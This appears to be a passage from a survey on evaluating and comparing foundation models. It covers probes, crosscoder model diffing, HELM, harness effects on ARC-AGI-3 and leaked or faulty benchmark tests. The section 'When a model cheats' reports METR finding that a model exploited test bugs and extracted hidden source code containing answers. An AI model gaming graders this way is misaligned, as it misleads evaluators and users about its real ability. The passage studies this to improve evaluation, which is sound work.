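The common parts of the two methods also pointed in almost unrelated directions, although their effects became more alike in later layers. Working out how a LoRA-adapted model judges film reviews therefore may not show how a prompted model does it, even if both start from the same weights.

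### What the results mean for testing

If adaptation mostly draws on existing abilities, inspecting the base model might show in advance what people can adapt it to do. Gröger and colleagues tested this with six rules for sorting lists of invented words into three groups, for example by the number of words or the number of vowels. For each rule, they trained a probe on each of four base models, then trained a shift adapter on the same model. Across the 24 combinations, the shift adapter never learned a rule that the probe could not read from the base model. The correlation between probe accuracy and adapter accuracy was 0.98, but this is mostly because both could learn three of the rules and both were close to guessing on the other three.

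LoRA is less restricted. The probe could not detect the number of vowels in any base model, but LoRA at rank 64 reached 55% and 52% accuracy on two of them, where guessing gives 33%. A failed probe on a base model therefore does not rule out teaching the model that skill.

When Gröger and colleagues tested each shift adapter on the 16 tasks it was not trained on, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on average, the same as with a random vector of the same length. This is encouraging for testers who hope that old results still apply after adaptation. But an average can hide gains and losses, and none of the 26 benchmarks tests for weakened refusals or emergent misalignment, which fine-tuning can cause. The study is a preprint, and because it used open models, its results may not extend to the largest commercial systems.

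### Looking for unknown changes

A developer who has fine-tuned a model may not know which changes to look for. In model diffing, researchers compare the internals of two models to find features that only one of them has. A common tool is the crosscoder, which describes the activity of both models with a shared list of features:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) bⱼ,  h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) cⱼ

Here fⱼ(x) is how strongly feature j is active on text x, and bⱼ and cⱼ are its directions in the base and chat models. Training adjusts all of these so that the sums match the real activity while keeping few features active at once. If bⱼ has zero length and cⱼ does not, the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

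*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows how this can give false positives. Training a standard crosscoder includes a penalty that grows with the lengths of the directions, to keep the number of active features low. Suppose both models have a feature for recipes, and giving it a direction in the base model would reduce the error by 0.02 but add 0.03 to the penalty. Training then shrinks that direction to zero, and a researcher may conclude that fine-tuning created the feature.

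*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their lengths, which removes this reason for a direction to shrink. It compares models with different designs, such as the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The researchers trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of matching tokens, half from web pages and half from chats. A language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it most. When a description seemed relevant to a difference in behaviour, the researchers checked it by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activity and observing the output. Steering can expose a plausible but wrong description, though it cannot reveal a difference that the crosscoder missed, for example because the texts that trigger it are rare.

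Researchers can find out how often such methods miss a change by testing them on models whose changes are already known. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) did this with ten narrowly fine-tuned models, some of which showed emergent misalignment. A method counted as successful if it found a relevant feature and steering confirmed that feature's effect.

| Method | Known changes found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
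| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| DSF, an earlier crosscoder variant | 6 |
| Crosscoder with a limit of 200 active features | 5 |
| Crosscoder with a limit of 400 active features | 4 |

Delta-Crosscoder reserves some of its features for differences between the two models, so shared features cannot crowd them out. Finding all ten changes is good evidence that this helps, but a method that misses a quarter of all changes would still find all ten about 6% of the time. The researchers also knew what each change was, which makes the right feature easier to recognise. The score counts missed changes but not false alarms, so a developer who does not know what to look for might still have to check many irrelevant features.

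### Access to both models

All these methods require access to a model's internals. Bommasani and colleagues warned that research that assumes such access can concentrate knowledge among the companies that own the models. They also feared that companies would exaggerate small advances in interpretability to justify using models that nobody understands well. They urged researchers to ask whether their work makes models interpretable to everyone, or only to other researchers and the models' owners.

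Comparing the base model with the adapted one requires more access than probing, because the tester needs both models' internal activity on the same texts. If the base model is open, she can download it and record its activity. When a company fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, usually only the provider has both sets of weights. Token probabilities, which some outside evaluators receive, are not enough for any of these methods.

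A provider could run a tester's texts through both models and return the vectors without handing over the weights. The tester could then train probes and crosscoders, though she would have to trust that the vectors came from those models. To intervene, she would also need the provider to let her change a model's activity during a run and see the new output.

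## How can foundation models be compared fairly?

People choosing between foundation models usually rely on published scores, but each score depends on both the base model and how it was adapted. Suppose model A classifies 85% of film reviews correctly after fine-tuning on 67,000 labelled reviews, and model B classifies 83% correctly with five solved examples in its prompt. We can't tell from these scores which base model is better.

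Bommasani and colleagues therefore want evaluators to count adaptation resources. These include the examples a developer trains on or puts in the prompt, any others she uses to choose the method, and the access the method requires, such as access to gradients for fine-tuning. Researchers can then see which method makes the best use of these resources, though the answer may differ for another base model.

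### Counting pretraining

Base models also differ in the resources their developers used for pretraining. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) estimated how much text four well-known models had learned from.

| Model | Date of paper | Words of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 3.3 billion |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 13 billion |
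| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 28 billion |
| T5 | October 2019 | 130 billion |

T5 scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, over 20 points more than BERT. But it was trained on about 40 times as much text, and Linzen saw no significant innovation in its design that would explain the improvement. A leaderboard that shows only the final score puts models that learn efficiently from little text at a disadvantage. Linzen proposed that researchers pretrain all models on the same standard corpus, with separate leaderboards for smaller and smaller parts of it. Some would contain fewer than 100 million words, and he expects a person to encounter fewer than 100 million before adulthood.

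Linzen wanted models that learn language as efficiently as people do. He accepted that the ordinary leaderboard may be useful to an engineer who only wants to use a finished model in a product. Bommasani and colleagues called his proposal scientifically principled but doubted that it would always be practical, because pretraining is expensive and commercial interests influence how much each developer spends. They suggested also counting the resources used for adaptation, which evaluators can do even when they have no control over pretraining.

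### Examples that help choose a prompt

A developer may have chosen a prompt with five solved examples by trying 20 prompts on 500 other labelled examples and keeping the best. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this tuned few-shot learning and argue that all 505 labelled examples should count, not just the five in the prompt. In true few-shot learning, the developer has only the five examples and must also use them to choose the prompt.

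To find out how much this matters, Perez and colleagues tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of facts, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. Cross-validation is one way to choose among the prompts using five examples. For each candidate prompt, the program adds four of the examples and records the probability that the model assigns to the right answer for the fifth, repeating this until each example has been left out once. It then keeps the prompt with the best overall result.

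Prompts chosen in this way were only slightly better than random ones. They were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompts, and closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. In smaller models, using up to 40 examples did not clearly help. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Perez and colleagues seem to have used the same examples to identify the best prompts and to measure their accuracy, so some of those prompts may have scored well by chance.

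An imaginary comparison shows how tuning can change which model comes first. Suppose model A's accuracy on film reviews is between 78% and 82%, depending on the prompt, and model B's is between 66% and 86%, with every value in each range equally likely. If a developer tries n random prompts and has enough labelled reviews to identify the best one, its expected accuracy is

lowest accuracy + (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy) × n / (n + 1)

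| Prompts tried for each model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 9 | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| 19 | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Model A is better for someone who will write one prompt and use it, and model B is better for someone who can test nine. A developer could also make either model lead by tuning only that one. Model A would lead by 5.6 points if she tested nine prompts for it and one for model B, and model B would lead by 4 points if she did the reverse.

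Perez and colleagues found a similar change of rank in a real comparison. ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning a model on 32 examples per task, had the highest few-shot score on SuperGLUE at the time, but its developers had used extra labelled examples to choose settings such as when to stop training. Perez and colleagues instead chose two of the settings with only the 32 examples, by cross-validation or a related method called minimum description length.

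| Method | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| ADAPET, as published | 77.3 |
| iPET, as published | 76.8 |
| PET, as published | 74.1 |
| ADAPET, settings chosen by minimum description length | 73.4 |
| GPT-3, as published | 73.2 |
| ADAPET, settings chosen by cross-validation | 73.0 |

Without the extra examples, ADAPET scored below PET and iPET, two earlier methods that it had seemed to improve on, so its published lead could have come from tuning. The comparison does not prove that the earlier methods were better. Perez and colleagues did not rerun them, and doubted that anyone had designed such sophisticated methods without looking at further labelled examples. ADAPET's scores also varied by two to three points between training sets.

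The extra examples can number over a million. CLIP became known for recognising the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without training on it. But Perez and colleagues noticed in CLIP's published code that its developers had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone had raised accuracy by 5%.

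### One procedure for every model

Members of the Stanford group built HELM, a benchmark that adapts every model in the same way (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*). They tested 30 models from 12 organisations, giving each the same prompts, normally with five solved examples. The benchmark had 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about a story or judging film reviews, and seven kinds of measure: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Some measures don't suit every scenario, so they covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations.

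Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9% of the core scenarios, even counting results from different papers obtained under different conditions. The papers that introduced T5 and one of Anthropic's models had no dataset in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. This took 4,939 runs, which required $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones.

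The most accurate model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which also led on robustness and fairness. Anthropic's model, with 52 billion parameters, was among the top three on all three measures, although a model from Microsoft and Nvidia was ten times as large. Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning has broad advantages, because these two models had been instruction-tuned and most of the others had not. The models were therefore not equally adapted when the test began, and giving every model the same prompt controls only the last step of adaptation.

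Measuring more than accuracy revealed problems that an accuracy ranking would have hidden. The Microsoft and Nvidia model was the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, with 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when the researchers introduced changes such as typos. In a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions followed common prejudices.

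HELM also tested whether how well a model predicts text indicates how well it does on tasks. Liang and colleagues measured text prediction in bits per byte, which is fairer than perplexity for comparing models that split text into different tokens. Across model families, bits per byte was still a poor predictor of accuracy. This may be partly because some of the models had trained on the text collection used for the measurement and others had not.

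However, a uniform procedure can badly underestimate a model that it doesn't suit. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, Meta's OPT was one of the most accurate models, at 79.1%, when each option came in a separate prompt without solved examples. It scored 30.2%, little better than guessing, when all the options appeared together in one prompt after five solved examples. The two procedures differ in more than the layout, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. The better procedure also varied from model to model, which Liang and colleagues called a fundamental challenge for fair standardisation.

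"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM, 2022) used simple, generic prompts to encourage developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language. The paper acknowledges that more elaborate prompts could have led to different findings. HELM's 2022 rankings therefore show which models performed best with plain prompts, and the order might have been different if equal effort had gone into finding a good prompt for each model.

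HELM is still available but has become less active. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) added a leaderboard of seven Arabic benchmarks in December 2025, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released a new version of the software, *crfm-helm 0.5.16* (2026), in April 2026. The project is now in maintenance mode. According to CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, new versions appear only as needed, and the maintainers no longer have time to support research collaborations.

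### One model, two harnesses

Recent models often work through long tasks in many steps, so the harness can affect their scores as much as a prompt did in 2022. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a score of 60% does not mean that it solved 60% of the games.

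*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives the model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The table shows the scores, and the costs to the nearest thousand dollars, at different levels of reasoning.

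| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

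The harness affected performance more than the reasoning effort did. The model did far better, and at lower cost, in the Provider Adapter harness with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum effort.

ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things. The 62.7% shows how GPT-6 Astra compares with other companies' models when all of them use the same minimal interface, while the 99.9% shows how well it can do with features its provider designed for it. Customers who will use those features can learn more from the second score, but they cannot fairly compare it with another model's score in the Standard harness.

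Many people compared scores from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, describes how the 99.9% score spread alongside the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored in the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

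Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI had complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

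OpenAI recommends comparing models under settings like these because its products use them. The company benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with GPT-6 Astra confirm that such settings can make a large difference. Those results don't show how much other companies' models would gain from those companies' own features. A ranking that gave only OpenAI's models this help would be unfair. ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses, clearly labeled.

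### When a model cheats

How evaluators treat cheating can change a score even more than the harness does. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

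| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's success rate can depend on how the tester counts attempts that pass by cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solves it properly four times, fails three times and passes by cheating three times. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts the cheating attempts as failures, 57% if the tester leaves them out, and 70% if the tester counts them as successes.

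The first figure, 11.3 hours, follows METR's usual method. It estimates how long a task the model can complete within the rules, given how often it breaks them. It may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks on which it broke the rules without doing so. The highest figure estimates how long a task the model can get past the automatic grader by any means. It is a poor measure of useful work, because an employer who wants a working program gains nothing from one that only fools a test.

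Excluding attempts in which a model cheated is fair only if the model cheats about equally often on tasks that it could and could not solve. If it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, excluding those attempts removes likely failures and makes the model look better. The exclusion also left METR with no data on several long tasks that were especially informative, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

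METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers who use the same scoring rule could still get different results.

### Leaked and faulty questions

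A comparison under identical conditions is still unfair if one model's training text included the test questions. A bug left some test material in GPT-3's training text, so Brown and colleagues flagged test questions that shared a long run of words with that text. They then compared GPT-3's score on the whole test with its score on the unflagged questions. On most tests, the two scores were nearly the same.

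Such a comparison is hard to interpret. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, but 78% of the 700 that don't overlap with its training text. It must have answered about 85% of the other 300 correctly. It may have memorized some of those answers, or the 300 questions may simply be easier. The overlap check also misses questions that appeared in the training text in different words.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used programming benchmarks. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes faults in many of these tests and signs that models had seen the solutions.

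OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

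This amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the other 418 are sound, a model that solved all of them and no faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so there was little room left for legitimate improvement. The true limit could be lower, because OpenAI did not examine the problems that o3 solved reliably.

A model can pass some of the faulty tests if it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled this setting from a later version of the software.

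OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some problems. The Google model did so for one problem when given only its ID. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained as a result, so nobody can correct the ranking by subtracting a fixed amount.

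OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. A review assisted by AI agents found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers found them in 34.1%.

The best models had meanwhile reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, but a model with that pass rate passed about 587, so at least 75 of its passes came from broken tasks. Some of the tests are too lenient rather than too strict and accept incomplete solutions, so broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

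Benchmark makers can reduce leaks by keeping the questions private, as both OpenAI and Perez et al. suggest. But outsiders then cannot look for faults unless the benchmark's owner gives them access. The engineers found the problems in SWE-bench Verified, for example, by reading its tests. One solution is to keep the questions private while a benchmark is in use, have independent experts check them, and publish them when a new set replaces them.

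### Standard conditions or best effort?

HELM and ARC Prize's Standard harness test every model under the same conditions. This makes comparisons easy to run and repeat, and it prevents a company from winning just by tuning its own model more. But no set of conditions is neutral. A common procedure can lower a model's score when a better-suited prompt or harness would raise it, as happened with OPT on HellaSwag and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

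In a best-effort test, the tester looks for the prompt, tools and settings that get the best performance from each model, which gives a better estimate of what the model can do. This is the right approach for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because someone who wants to misuse it will also look for the best method. A model that finds 5% of the security holes in a set of programs under standard conditions may still be dangerous, since fine-tuning can raise a score greatly, as it did for GPT-3 on MNLI.

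Even in a best-effort test, success proves more than failure does, because the tester may not have found the right method. Best-effort scores are also hard to compare, since a company usually knows its own model better than an outside tester does. If its engineers spend three months on their model and one afternoon on a rival's, the difference in scores is partly due to the extra time they spent on their own.

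A third approach is to give each model the same budget instead of the same prompt. For film reviews, a tester could allow each model 500 labelled reviews, nine prompts and $100, then use the prompt that works best for each. She could repeat the test with larger and smaller budgets, because the models' ranking may change, as it did for models A and B. This approach follows from the Stanford group's argument for counting adaptation resources, and would suit a company that knows how much it can spend.

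Equal budgets have drawbacks too. Trying nine prompts instead of one for each of 30 models in 16 scenarios takes 4,320 runs instead of 480, not counting any runs to test other budgets. A model also has an advantage outside the budget if people have already found good prompts for it. Perez and colleagues therefore advise against reusing settings already tuned on the same benchmark.

For most purposes, standard conditions are a sensible starting point for deciding which of many models to examine more closely. A company can then test the two or three best in the harness it will use. A regulator who needs to know whether a model could cause serious harm should put most of the effort into finding the strongest adaptation, and treat a low score under standard conditions as a reason to keep looking.

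### What a published score should state

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the tester obtained it. The table shows the minimum they need to know about an imaginary score of 84.0%, which model B achieved on film reviews with the best of nine prompts.

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Model B, version of 1 September 2026, medium reasoning effort |
| Pretraining | 10 trillion tokens; computation not disclosed |
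| Adaptation | No fine-tuning by the tester; full text of the prompt attached, with five solved examples |
| Examples for choosing the adaptation | 500 labelled reviews, separate from the test |
| Search | Nine prompts tried, all attached; the most accurate one kept |
| Access | Text outputs only |
| Harness | One attempt per review; no tools or memory |
| Scoring | Program compares the label with the answer key; unreadable answers and cheating count as errors |
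| Test questions | 1,000 reviews, never published; two people checked every label |
| Overlap with training text | Unknown; all reviews written after the model's release |
| Result | 84.0%, 95% confidence interval 81.7% to 86.3% |
| Number of times the tester ran the test | Once |
| Cost | $12 for the test and $54 for the search |
| Who ran the test | An outside tester, paid by the provider, which could not veto the result |

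A tester who runs the final test ten times and reports the best result has used the test for tuning. Perez and colleagues recommend settling on a method first, running the test once if possible, and reporting the number of runs. The confidence interval in the table covers only the chance variation from drawing 1,000 reviews, so to show how much the answers vary between runs, a tester has to plan the repeats in advance and report all of them.

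The last row matters because a provider may control what an outside tester can publish. METR says its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
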